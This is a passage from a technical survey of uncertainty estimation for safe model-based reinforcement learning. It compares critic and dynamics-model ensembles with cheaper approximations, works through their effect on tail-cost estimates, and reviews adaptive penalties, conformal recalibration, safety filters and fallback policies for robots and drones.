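where $\bar Q$ and $s_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' predictions. They tested it on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way from recordings of undirected runs. In one of the two largest mazes, the average score rose from 46.8 with four critics to 72.6 with 64, and in the other from 58.2 to 71.4. On the medium mazes it rose from 83 to about 89. The gains in the large mazes are substantial, but Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each ensemble size. On simpler running tasks, going from four critics to 64 made no noticeable difference.

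The best results in the large mazes used $\beta=-8$. If $\bar Q+\beta s_Q$ were a quantile of a normal distribution, this value would correspond to a probability below one in a quadrillion. The setting is therefore a tuned penalty, and the gain from 64 critics shows only that their spread was more useful for choosing actions.

MSG can also add a second penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that very small ensembles benefited more from it. In the large maze where the score rose to 72.6, MSG performed best without this penalty when it had 64 critics, but needed it to perform best with four. Beeson and Montana (2023) studied a similar trade-off in *Balancing policy constraint and ensemble size in uncertainty-based offline reinforcement learning* and found that a stronger constraint allows a smaller ensemble without loss of reward. Staying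 close to the data can reduce the risk, but it does not make the remaining risk easier to measure with few draws.

How the critics train turned out to matter more than their number. A critic learns from a target that combines the observed reward with a prediction for the next state. In MSG, critic $i$ uses its own prediction:

$$y_i=r+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a').$$

Many earlier algorithms, including SAC-N, computed one pessimistic target from all the critics and trained every critic on it. The difference between separate and shared targets resembles the one between TS∞ and TS1. With separate targets, a critic's error persists through the whole chain of predictions and the algorithm computes the spread at the end, whereas with a shared target it computes the spread at each step and then passes it backwards.

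Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks, the shared version can turn the penalty into a bonus, because the backward pass can give some of the spreads a negative weight. In 221 of 1,000 small simulations, at least one action received such a bonus. In the mazes, both versions with shared targets failed completely, whether they used four critics or 64. On 7 of the 12 datasets for the running tasks, increasing the ensemble from four to 64 significantly reduced the reward of the version that takes the lowest prediction. A larger ensemble can therefore reduce performance if the algorithm combines its members badly.

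The same experiments suggest that training time can grow more slowly than the number of ensemble members. Training with 64 separate critics was about nine times slower than with one, and about six times slower than with four, because a graphics processor can run many small networks in parallel. An ensemble of 59 small dynamics models may therefore need less than 59 times the computing time of one. This saving disappears when the networks are large enough that a single one occupies the whole processor.

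### What the cheaper methods share and what they sample

The cheaper methods avoid most of the cost by reusing weights or training runs. Each restricts the ways in which its draws can differ.

**Monte Carlo dropout** uses a network trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at every training step. Dropout stays on after training, so each random selection gives a slightly different network. These networks share the same weights, and the spread of their predictions depends strongly on the chosen dropout rate. Suppose a prediction is the sum of 100 terms of 0.2 each, and dropout removes each term with probability 20% and rescales the others to preserve the average. The predictions then have mean 20 and standard deviation 1. Training on ten times as much data should reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but if it led to the same weights, the standard deviation would still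 be 1.

**SWAG**, the method LAMBDA uses, draws weights from around the path of one training run. The **Laplace approximation** instead centres a normal distribution on the final weights $\hat w$ and derives its width from the curvature of the loss:

$$p(w\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\hat w,\,H^{-1}),$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, including the term for the prior. Where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights closely and the distribution is narrow. For 10,000 weights, $H$ has 100 million entries, so implementations usually simplify it or apply it only to the last layer. Both methods can supply any number of draws, but all of them lie around one solution. If a different set of weights fits the data equally well and predicts a crash, neither method will find it from there.

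**Snapshot ensembles** search for several solutions in one training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, repeatedly falls and then jumps back up. The algorithm saves a copy of the network at each low point, and the jump pushes the weights towards another solution. Each cycle produces one member and starts from the previous member's weights.

Other methods train several members inside one network. A **multi-head network** has a common body and a separate output layer for each member. If the body gives a wet floor and a dry floor the same internal representation, no head can predict that the robot slips on only one of them. **BatchEnsemble** shares a weight matrix $W$ in every layer and gives member $i$ two vectors that rescale its rows and columns:

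$$W_i=W\circ(r_i s_i^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. In a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, the members share 40,000 weights, and each adds 400 of its own. **MIMO** (multi-input multi-output) feeds several examples into one network at once and trains it to give a separate prediction for each. At test time it receives copies of the same input, and its outputs serve as the members' predictions. **Packed-Ensembles** divide a network's layers into groups that do not exchange information. The groups work like separate small networks that run in one pass, so they share less than heads do, but each has less capacity than a full network.

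**Hypermodels** and **epistemic neural networks** take a random number or vector $z$, the epistemic index, as an extra input. A hypermodel turns $z$ into the weights of another network. An epistemic neural network uses $z$ directly in its prediction, and each value of $z$ stands for one possible function. An **epinet** is a small network of this kind attached to a conventional one, so the larger network has to process each input only once. The number of distinct draws is unlimited if $z$ can take any value, but is only ten if $z$ has ten possible values.

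| Method | Training cost | Cost of $S$ predictions for one input | Draws available | What tests have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | $M$ training runs | $M$ passes | $M$ | Reward, accuracy, average uncertainty |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | $S$ passes | Practically unlimited | Error ranking; interval coverage up to 95% (Jadhav and colleagues) |
| SWAG | One run plus stored weights | $S$ passes | Unlimited | Accuracy, calibration; episode costs in LAMBDA |
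| Laplace | One run plus curvature | $S$ passes | Unlimited | Average uncertainty (Wimmer and colleagues) |
| Snapshot ensemble | About one run | $M$ passes | One per cycle | Accuracy |
| BatchEnsemble | Few extra weights, more computation | $M$ passes | $M$ | Reward (Ghasemipour and colleagues) |
| MIMO | About one run | One pass | $M$ | Reward (Ghasemipour and colleagues) |
| Packed-Ensembles | About one run | One pass | $M$ | Accuracy, calibration |
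| Multi-head network | About one run | One pass | $M$ | Reward (Ghasemipour and colleagues) |
| Hypermodel | One run of a larger network | $S$ sets of weights and passes | Depends on $z$ | Exploration |
| Epinet | About one run | One large pass, $S$ small ones | Depends on $z$ | Joint predictions |

Only one result in the table concerns coverage as high as 95%, and it is for sea temperatures. None of these tests compares an estimated 95% quantile or CVaR of a policy's cost with the true value.

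Some of the savings also shrink when an algorithm simulates whole trajectories. The heads of a multi-head network can share one pass through the common body only while they receive the same input. Their predictions differ after the first simulated step, so the body then has to process a different state for each head. For the same reason, an epinet can no longer run its large base network just once per step.

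Each trajectory has to keep the same dropout mask, sampled weights or epistemic index from start to finish. An implementation that draws a new mask at every step in effect uses TS1 and loses much of the spread, even if the masks represent the uncertainty well.

### A thousand draws from a narrow approximation

Suppose a method that needs little compute correctly estimates the average cost as 20 but gives a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3. With 1,000 draws, its estimate of the 95% quantile is 21.6, with a standard error of about 0.07, but the correct quantile is 24.9. The true cost exceeds the estimate with probability 29% instead of 5%.

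If $q_a$ is the quantile of the approximation, $\sigma_a$ its standard deviation and $q$ the correct quantile, the expected squared error with $S$ draws is roughly

$$(q_a-q)^2+\frac{4.5\,\sigma_a^2}{S}.$$

The factor 4.5 applies to the 95% quantile of a normal distribution. More draws shrink the second term but not the first. In the example, the first term is 10.8 and the second is 0.0045, so going from 1,000 draws to a million would make almost no difference.

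Five draws from the correct distribution do better here, although they are far from accurate. Their maximum has a mean of 23.5 and a standard deviation of 2.0, which gives a root-mean-square error of 2.5, compared with 3.3 for the thousand narrow draws. But even a rough approximation could beat the five draws. If its standard deviation were 1.5, half the correct value, its error would also be 2.5, and any standard deviation between 1.5 and the correct value of 3 would give a smaller error.

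The approximation needs to be somewhat better when judged by how often the true cost exceeds the bound. With a standard deviation of 1.5, this would happen 21% of the time, compared with 17% for the worst of five correct draws. The two rates would match at a standard deviation of about 1.8, or 59% of the correct spread. Methods that take little computation could therefore improve on small ensembles if their spread were known to be roughly right and the tail had a normal shape. However, the draws don't reveal how wide the correct distribution is.

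A Laplace approximation can give more epistemic uncertainty than an ensemble on one problem and less on another. Wimmer and colleagues compared ten separately trained networks with ten draws from a Laplace approximation. When they trained on 1% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the epistemic component was 0.0174 for the networks and 0.766 for the Laplace draws, 44 times as much. On the full CIFAR-10 data, it was 0.0706 for the networks and 0.0275 for the Laplace draws. Nobody knows the exact posterior in either case, so we can't tell from these figures which method is closer to it.

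Using few draws can limit the measured epistemic uncertainty even when the approximation is wide. Mutual information between $M$ models cannot exceed $\log M$, so on Wimmer and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 for ten classes, the epistemic component cannot exceed 0.70 with five draws. In the example with 1% of the digits, five Laplace draws gave 0.583 and ten gave 0.766, which is above the limit for five. More draws therefore help when the approximation contains more disagreement than a few draws can show.

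Tests of Monte Carlo dropout are less ambiguous, at least for central intervals. Jadhav and colleagues compared their diffusion model with a dropout network, using 100 draws from each. The dropout network's 50% intervals contained the truth only 41.1% of the time, and its 70% intervals did so 65.1% of the time, so 100 draws did not correct a spread that was too small in the middle of the distribution. The 95% intervals fell short by only one percentage point, so this experiment does not show that dropout misses the tail badly. However, coverage was averaged over 20 days of a marine heatwave and many neighbouring points in the sea, which may hide places where it was much worse.

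In Khalin and colleagues' medical tests, dropout was worse at identifying likely errors than the confidence score of a single ordinary network. Compared with that score, dropout raised their measure, in which lower is better, by 11% for blood-test images and 6% for the medical questions. An ensemble's prediction variance lowered it by 4% and 5%. The measure reflects how well each method ranks predictions by likely error, so these differences cannot be converted into errors in a quantile.

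### Testing the substitutes in RL

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested multi-head networks, MIMO and BatchEnsemble against separately trained critics. On the simpler running tasks with four critics, the efficient methods were competitive, and BatchEnsemble was the best of them. In the mazes they failed with most settings, whether they had four critics or 64.

With 64 critics, the multi-head network trained at 88% of the speed of a single critic, MIMO at 61% and BatchEnsemble at 29%, compared with 11% for separate networks. BatchEnsemble saves memory but still needs a pass for each member to update the policy. If the number of draws had been the main problem, 64 heads should have helped more than they did. A plausible explanation is that critics sharing most of their weights disagree too little, which would fit the failure of shared targets. But a reward score combines the effects of the spread,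 the average prediction and the ease of training, so the experiment doesn't establish which of them caused the failure.

Testing a substitute on several predictions jointly is more informative than testing it on each one separately. Suppose a robot slips at a corner with probability 10% if the floor is dry and 90% if it is wet. Both conditions are equally likely, and the floor does not change during an episode. The probability of slipping on a single visit is then 50%. A model that treats every visit as an independent coin toss also gives 50%, so testing single predictions would not reveal its error. But the true probability of slipping on all of ten visits in an episode is 17%, while the coin-toss model gives 0.1%. The distribution of a safety cost summed over an episode depends on such joint probabilities.

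*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2023) evaluated epinets on joint predictions, scoring the probability that a model gave to a whole group of labels. It reported that networks with an epinet outperformed ensembles of hundreds of members with a small fraction of the computation. This is the best argument for a substitute that needs less computation, because the score is higher when a model keeps its uncertainty consistent across inputs, as using the same ensemble member throughout a trajectory does.

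Average scores give little weight to rare events. With a logarithmic score, predicting 1% for a crash whose true probability is 2% worsens the average score by 0.004. Predicting 50% for an event whose true probability is 60% worsens it by 0.020, five times as much. A method could therefore improve its score by refining its predictions of common events, even while predicting half the true probability of a crash.

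Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, report less favourable results for these networks and for ensembles. They fitted three models to a one-dimensional curve with gaps between clusters of data: an ensemble of ten networks, an epistemic network with an ordinary random network as its prior, and an epistemic network with a different prior. Each epistemic network's index had ten possible values, so all three models provided ten draws. The ensemble and the network with the ordinary prior lost their uncertainty in the gaps. The network with the different prior remained uncertain there, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

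The prior made the difference. Each epistemic network adds a fixed random function $g(x,z)$ to a trainable one, as the randomised priors described earlier do. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that their ordinary random network was nearly linear over the range of the data. Once training has cancelled a straight line at two clusters, it has also cancelled most of it in between. Their alternative is a sum of waves with random frequencies $\omega_j$ and phases $b_j$, drawn anew for each $z$:

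$$g(x,z)=\sqrt{\frac2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_j^\top x+b_j).$$

The engineer has to choose a length scale, which determines how quickly the waves vary and therefore how far from the data the uncertainty returns. The synthetic curve came from a Gaussian process, which suits this type of prior, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothness assumption may become limiting in higher dimensions. Still, the comparison shows that the same number of draws can give very different pictures of the curve between data points.

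They then used epistemic networks as critics, and another problem appeared. If a critic learns from its own prediction for the next state, the random function enters the target as if it were part of the reward:

$$\tilde r=r+\gamma\,g(s',a',z)-g(s,a,z).$$

Training then has to fit this noise as well as the real reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues separated the two by training one network on the reward, another to cancel $g$ where there are data, and a third to pass the remaining uncertainty backwards in time. On a pole-balancing task, the resulting uncertainty estimates were better at identifying unfamiliar states and predicting the size of the critic's errors.

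Diaz-Bone and colleagues got better exploration results by propagating the absolute values of the remaining uncertainty. If a trajectory has remaining terms of $+2$, $-2$ and $+1$, the signed sum (ignoring discounting) is 1, while the absolute values add up to 5. They note that the signed version preserves the full distribution over value functions. Taking absolute values gives that up for a stronger signal about where to explore, and would make the output harder to use as a quantile. Their complete algorithm, DEVOTE, matched or beat the other methods in the share of states it visited and collected more reward on two robot tasks.

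### Larger networks that disagree less

Using the additional computation for larger members can make a tail estimate worse. Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a large network can behave like an ensemble of smaller ones. Separately trained large networks then disagree less because each has already averaged over part of the variation.

Grouping members explicitly has the same effect. If the individual networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 3, averages of nine independent networks have a standard deviation of 1. An engineer who uses those averages as ensemble members would put the 95% quantile at 21.6 instead of 24.9. Part of this reduction is justified because averaging reduces seed error, but the shared error then makes up a larger part of the total even though the members disagree less. Adding more members of the same kind does not have this effect,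 since the spread between individual members approaches a fixed value as $M$ grows.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied simplified networks with fixed random features. When the ensemble members have more parameters than there are data points, an infinite ensemble makes essentially the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. They conclude that the variance between members reflects the expected effect of adding capacity and need not measure uncertainty in the usual sense.

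Disagreement is not always lost. When Wimmer and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layer in small networks on their simple classification problem, the epistemic component hardly changed. But those networks were tiny, so the conditions were far from those described by Kirsch and by Dern and colleagues.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues had already found a similar connection in image classifiers. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single wider network of about the same accuracy. For each image, they calculated how much both improved on one of the small networks. The ensemble and the wider network helped on largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

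An identity explains why disagreement can predict such gains. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, so lower is better. For any ensemble,

$$\text{Brier score of the average}=\text{average Brier score}-\text{variance between members}.$$

If two members put the probability of a collision at 10% and 90% and a collision occurs, their scores are 1.62 and 0.02, with an average of 0.82. Their combined prediction of 50% scores 0.50, and the difference of 0.32 equals the variance between their predictions. Variance between members therefore measures the gain from averaging them, whether or not it matches the uncertainty about the true dynamics.

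Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles disagree more on unfamiliar images, but the individual networks are less certain about those images too. Among images with the same average uncertainty across the networks, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Exact Bayesian inference on a simpler problem did show more variance on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment. They conclude that ensemble members should not be interpreted as true posterior samples. Dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO also followed the same trend as single networks in accuracy and average calibration on shifted images.

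These results, which concern classification and average scores, support replacing an ensemble with a larger network when the goal is accurate prediction. A larger network could also estimate a violation probability pooled over noise and epistemic uncertainty, if its predicted distribution were wide enough and persistent errors stayed the same throughout each trajectory. But it gives only one expected cost per policy, so it cannot show the share of plausible dynamics under which the policy stays within its limit.

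## Relying less on the tail estimate by using real data and fallback policies

Measurements from the real system can show whether an ensemble's spread is right, which a larger network or a thousand more draws cannot do. Some algorithms use these measurements to correct the spread or to adjust how cautious the policy is for a given spread. Others use the spread only for a simpler decision, such as whether to trust the model in a given state or when to switch to a policy already known to be safe. An engineer can use any of these methods with an ensemble of five models.

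### Adjusting the caution to measured costs

An engineer who adds a multiple of the spread to the predicted cost has to choose the multiplier. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the real system determine it. Their algorithm, CAP, replaces the predicted cost of each step with

$$c(s,a)+\kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. CAP looks for the most rewarding behaviour whose penalised cost stays within the limit $d$, runs it on the real system for one episode and measures the cost $J_t$. It then updates the multiplier:

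$$\kappa_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\kappa_t+\alpha(J_t-d)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and a limit of 25, an episode with a cost of 35 raises $\kappa$ by 0.1, and one with a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. Ma and colleagues call this a proportional-integral controller, a standard control-engineering method that reacts to both the current error and the sum of past errors, but their formula contains only the sum.

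They also derive a penalty that comes with a guarantee. For a finite table of $n_S$ states and $n_A$ actions, let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the data contain a state-action pair. With probability $1-\delta$, any policy that meets the limit under the penalty

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{8N(s,a)}\ln\frac{4n_Sn_A}{\delta}},$$

scaled by a constant that depends on the possible costs, also meets it in reality. In their test, a robot moves around a grid of 64 squares with four actions. For $\delta=5\%$, the formula gives about $8.9/\sqrt N$. The quantity it bounds is a distance between probability distributions that never exceeds 1, so the bound says nothing until a pair has occurred about 80 times. The whole experiment collects 15,000 steps, or 59 per pair on average. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy qualifies, and they use $\kappa/\sqrt N$ instead.

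CAP had no reported violations on 100 random grids, with 30 successive policies on each. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies violated the limit. A fixed $\kappa$ of 0.1 reduced this to 0.7 but earned 8% less reward than CAP. Part of CAP's success may come from its starting value of $\kappa=10$, which it halves until some policy qualifies. The paper also explains an unusually high reward in the first round by saying that the first policy may violate the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero violations.

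Ma and colleagues used ensembles of five models for two larger tasks. In one, a simulated robot had to run within a speed limit, and in the other, a car had to drive without ever skidding.

| $\kappa$ | Robot: reward | Robot: cost (limit 152) | Robot: violations in 100 episodes | Car: reward | Car: cost (limit 0) | Car: violations in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
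| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive (CAP) | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

A fixed $\kappa$ of 1 was safer than CAP on both tasks, but it earned 25% less reward on the first and 71% less on the second. CAP found a reasonable compromise without needing to try several values of $\kappa$. On the car task, CAP could only become more cautious, because with a limit of zero the gap $J_t-d$ is never negative.

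The two tasks also used different measures of uncertainty. For the car, $u$ was the disagreement between the members. For the robot, it was the largest noise level that any of the five members predicted, which is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. That CAP worked with either is less surprising than it seems, because the update controls the average cost whatever $u$ measures. Adding up the updates over $T$ episodes gives

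$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_t\;\le\;d+\frac{\kappa_{T+1}-\kappa_1}{\alpha T}.$$

If $\kappa$ rises from 1 to 6 over 100 episodes with $\alpha=0.1$, the average measured cost is at most 0.5 above the limit. The inequality doesn't depend on the number of members or their accuracy. A poor uncertainty measure leads to a large $\kappa$ and a loss of reward instead. (In the experiments, an optimiser called Adam rescaled the steps, so the inequality describes the published rule rather than those particular runs.)

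But the controller works badly when disasters are rare. The policy from the first section has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 2,500 in the hundredth. With a limit of 25, each clean episode lowers $\kappa$ by $25\alpha$, and the crash raises it by $2{,}475\alpha$. The controller therefore lowers the level of caution 99 times in a row, so it is at its lowest just before the crash.

An engineer could make the controller track the frequency of violations by replacing $J_t-d$ with $V_t-\delta$, where $V_t$ is 1 if the episode exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, each violation would raise $\kappa$ by $0.95\alpha$ and each clean episode would lower it by $0.05\alpha$, so 19 clean episodes would cancel out one violation. The controller would still raise $\kappa$ only after a violation. If the tolerance were 1% and the policy violated the limit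 exactly that often, the first violation would take 100 episodes on average to occur. Relying on violations to adjust $\kappa$ may be acceptable if each one scratches a bumper, but not if it destroys the drone.

### A CVaR threshold that follows the measured cost

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu et al., 2024) applies similar feedback to a CVaR constraint. Its algorithm, D-ATACOM, relies on known robot dynamics instead of an ensemble. A learned critic predicts a normal distribution for the discounted cost of future constraint violations, and the algorithm restricts the robot to actions that keep the CVaR of this distribution below a threshold $\eta$.

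A perfectly safe robot would have no future violations, so the natural threshold is zero. But the critic's predicted mean is always slightly positive, and a threshold of zero would also prevent exploration. After each episode, D-ATACOM therefore compares the measured cost $G$ from each visited state onwards with a budget $B$, and adjusts $\eta$ to bring the two sides of

$$G-B\approx\mathrm{CVaR}-\eta$$

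closer together. The threshold falls when costs are over budget and rises when they are under it.

Solving for the threshold gives $\eta\approx B+(\mathrm{CVaR}-G)$, which cancels much of the caution that CVaR adds. With the figures from the running example (mean 20, CVaR at 95% of 26.2) and a budget of 25, the threshold moves towards $25+26.2-20=31.2$. The policy therefore passes, and would keep passing until its average cost reached 25. Günster and colleagues also use a loss function that gives less weight to outliers, which further reduces the effect of rare, high-cost episodes.

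D-ATACOM's separate memory for unsafe transitions is more useful for rare events. As a policy becomes safer, these transitions become scarce and eventually drop out of the limited memory from which the critic learns. D-ATACOM therefore stores them separately and includes some in every training batch. An engineer could do the same with near-collisions when training an ensemble, although showing the networks more near-collisions than actually occur can distort the frequencies they predict.

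Günster and colleagues ran each method 25 times on three simulated tasks. D-ATACOM learned fastest among the safe RL methods on a cart-pole task, with few violations. On a task where a mobile robot had to avoid another robot's moving arm, it was the safest and most successful method. In air hockey it was safer than the other methods that had to learn the constraint, but it learned more slowly and hit the puck more cautiously near the edges. Günster and colleagues attribute its success at avoiding collisions mostly to its use of the known dynamics, so the adaptive threshold's contribution is unclear from these results. The critic also needs data from unsafe states to learn, which they name as an obstacle to training on real robots.

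### Recalibrating the spread on real flights

Real data can also correct the spread itself. Suppose an engineer keeps $n$ flights out of the training data. For flight $i$, the ensemble predicts a cost $m_i$ with a spread $s_i$, and the measured cost is $C_i$. The standardised error is

$$r_i=\frac{C_i-m_i}{s_i}.$$

If the spread is right and the errors are normal, about 5% of these values exceed 1.645. If 20% do, the engineer can recalibrate by raising the multiplier until only 5% of the flights exceed the bound.

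Conformal prediction adds a guarantee for finite samples. Its rank rule, described earlier, picks the error $r^*$ at rank $\lceil0.95(n+1)\rceil$, which gives $m+r^*s$ as the upper bound on the next flight's cost. The cost stays within this bound with probability at least 95%, however few members the ensemble has and however inaccurate they are. This guarantee requires the $n$ calibration flights and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order.

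The rank must not exceed $n$, so a finite bound requires at least 19 flights at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level. With exactly 19 flights, $r^*$ is the largest error. The worst-member rule requires the same numbers of ensemble members, but the flights are on the real system, so their data come from the true dynamics. This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. The stronger guarantee for one particular bound again requires 59 flights.

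Unlike larger ensembles, this method corrects errors that the members share. Suppose the members predict a cost of 20 with a spread of 3, but the measured costs have mean 26 and standard deviation 4. The cost then exceeds the usual bound of 24.9 on 61% of flights. A large calibration set gives $r^*=4.2$ and a bound of 32.6, which is the correct 95% quantile. But if all flights start under the same conditions, $m$ and $s$ are the same every time and cancel out of the calculation, so the bound is one of the measured costs. The ensemble helps only if it can predict which flights will have higher costs, for instance from the wind or the starting position.

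Single transitions far outnumber flights, but they support claims about single steps only. To guarantee 95% for all 25 steps of a flight without assuming independence, each step needs a 99.8% guarantee, which takes at least 499 calibration transitions. As with the bootstrap, transitions from the same flight are not independent, so they are not exchangeable with those from a new flight. The engineer can avoid both problems by recording only the largest standardised error of each flight, and 19 flights are then enough again. This method still checks only predictions that start from recorded states, whereas in a simulated trajectory the model's errors feed into its later predictions.

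The guarantee also averages over easy and difficult situations. In the earlier example of 1,000 held-out transitions with two near-collisions, intervals that miss both can still cover 99.8% of the data. And this kind of conformal bound gives a quantile rather than a CVaR.

A more basic problem is that safe RL keeps changing the policy. Suppose the engineer calibrates on flights at two metres per second, and the optimiser then finds a policy that flies at four. The ensemble's errors at low speed are a poor guide to its errors at high speed, so the new flights are not exchangeable with the old ones. If 10% of the probability moves to flights unlike those under the old policy, coverage can fall from 95% to 85%. The optimiser can make this worse because it tends to select policies whose costs the calibrated bound underestimates.

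One remedy is to recalibrate after every change, but 75 policy updates at 19 flights each would take 1,425 flights. Another is to reweight the old flights by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to choose the same actions. The unknown dynamics cancel out of these weights, but the weights grow quickly. If the new policy is 20% more likely to choose the recorded action at each of 25 steps, the flight's weight is $1.2^{25}\approx95$. A few such flights can outweigh all the others, which leaves hardly any calibration data. Both remedies also need real flights with a policy not yet shown to be safe.

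### Trusting the models only where they agree

Deciding where the model is accurate enough to use at all is a less demanding use of disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper et al., 2026) applies this idea in a safety filter called UPSi. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes. It allows the action if it can plan a safe continuation, and otherwise substitutes the closest action for which such a plan exists. The plan must end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

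UPSi first computes the share of the predicted variance that comes from noise. For one state variable, this is

$$g=\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2+\sigma_{\text{disagreement}}^2}.$$

With several variables, UPSi averages this share over them and relies on the model only where the average is at least $\xi$, a threshold that the engineer sets. In the speed predictions from the first section, the members' disagreement was 0.06 metres per second in a familiar situation and 0.64 in an unfamiliar one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the shares are 0.96 and 0.18, so with a threshold of 0.9 UPSi would rely on the model only in the familiar situation.

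Within the trusted region, UPSi does not use the disagreement and instead calculates how far noise could push the system from its planned path. For each step, it computes an ellipsoid containing the states that the system could reach from the previous ellipsoid, with allowances for noise and for the error from treating the dynamics as linear over short distances. A plan passes if every ellipsoid stays within the safety limits and the trusted region, and the last one lies in the set of permanently safe states.

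Under several assumptions, Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these ellipsoids contain every state the system can reach. The noise must be bounded, and the dynamics must be smooth, with known limits on how quickly their slopes and the noise level can change. In the trusted region, the ensemble members must never underestimate the noise, and their average prediction must be unbiased. The full safety argument also requires an initial safe controller and a model that keeps improving with more data.

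The assumption of unbiased predictions is critical because it rules out shared error wherever the members agree. Frauenknecht and colleagues say it typically holds if the networks have enough capacity. It would fail for the drone that carried a one-kilogram parcel on every recorded flight. With a heavier parcel, the members would still agree closely, and UPSi would rely on their wrong predictions.

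Having only five members also makes the trust decision noisy. A threshold of 0.9 tolerates an epistemic variance of up to one ninth of the noise variance. If the members are independent normal draws and the true epistemic variance is twice the tolerated value, an ensemble of five still accepts the state 36% of the time. At four times the tolerated value, it does so 13% of the time. These error rates are high, but this kind of classification is still easier with five networks than estimating a 95% quantile. Averaging over variables can also hide disagreement. If the members disagreed completely about one of a drone's 12 state variables, the average could still be $11/12$, or 0.92, which is above the threshold.

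Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that earlier filters based on neural-network ensembles, including Gronauer and colleagues' X-MPSC, do not prevent plans that exploit the model's errors where epistemic uncertainty is high. They therefore consider those filters' reachable sets heuristic, and attribute frequent failures to this. They tested UPSi against X-MPSC on three simulated tasks, with eight runs each and five networks per ensemble.

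| | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Threshold $\xi$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a valid plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
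| Seconds per optimisation, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.7 | 10–26 |

UPSi had fewer constraint violations during training than X-MPSC, especially on the cart and drone tasks, and its policies earned about as much reward as those trained without a filter. UPSi changed the policy's actions more often than X-MPSC did, although each change may have been small. The computing times are too long for real-time use on the drone.

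These benchmark experiments did not test the version with the proof. Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simpler formula without the allowance for linearisation, and required only the centre of each ellipsoid to lie in the trusted region. They checked the full ellipsoids separately, on a cart-pole system with known constants and a very accurate model, where the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. They chose UPSi's settings by a grid search on the benchmark tasks but took X-MPSC's from its original paper. The two filters also compute their reachable sets differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the trust rule.

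The simplified version cuts the predicted distribution off at a stated probability, which is 70% for the pendulum, 95% for the cart and 40% for the drone. The drone's low figure still leaves a wide margin because it applies to all 12 variables jointly. For a limit on a single variable, such as the roll angle, the margin is 3.2 standard deviations, and normally distributed noise exceeds that in one direction only 0.07% of the time. The pendulum's margin is 1.6 standard deviations, and noise exceeds that 6% of the time. All these percentages account only for noise, so they do not limit the probability that the model is wrong.

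### Handing over to a policy known to be safe

If engineers already have a cautious policy that works, an algorithm can try a better one and switch back before the safety budget runs out. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents such an algorithm, called SOOPER. Its fallback policy can come from a simulator or recorded data.

At every step, SOOPER estimates what the rest of the episode would cost if the robot took the new policy's proposed action $a$ and then followed the fallback policy. It simulates this with the ensemble's average prediction and adds a penalty for disagreement:

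$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the members' predictions. The new policy stays in control as long as the cost so far plus the discounted estimate remains below the limit $d$. Suppose the limit is 25, the robot has already incurred a cost of 12, and the fallback policy would add a predicted 9. Without a penalty the total is 21, and the new policy continues. With a penalty of 5 the total is 26, and the fallback policy takes over.

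SOOPER trains the new policy in simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the handover rule would apply. The policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would earn from there, so it has an incentive to do better without triggering a handover. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early ending, costs on two tasks remained high.

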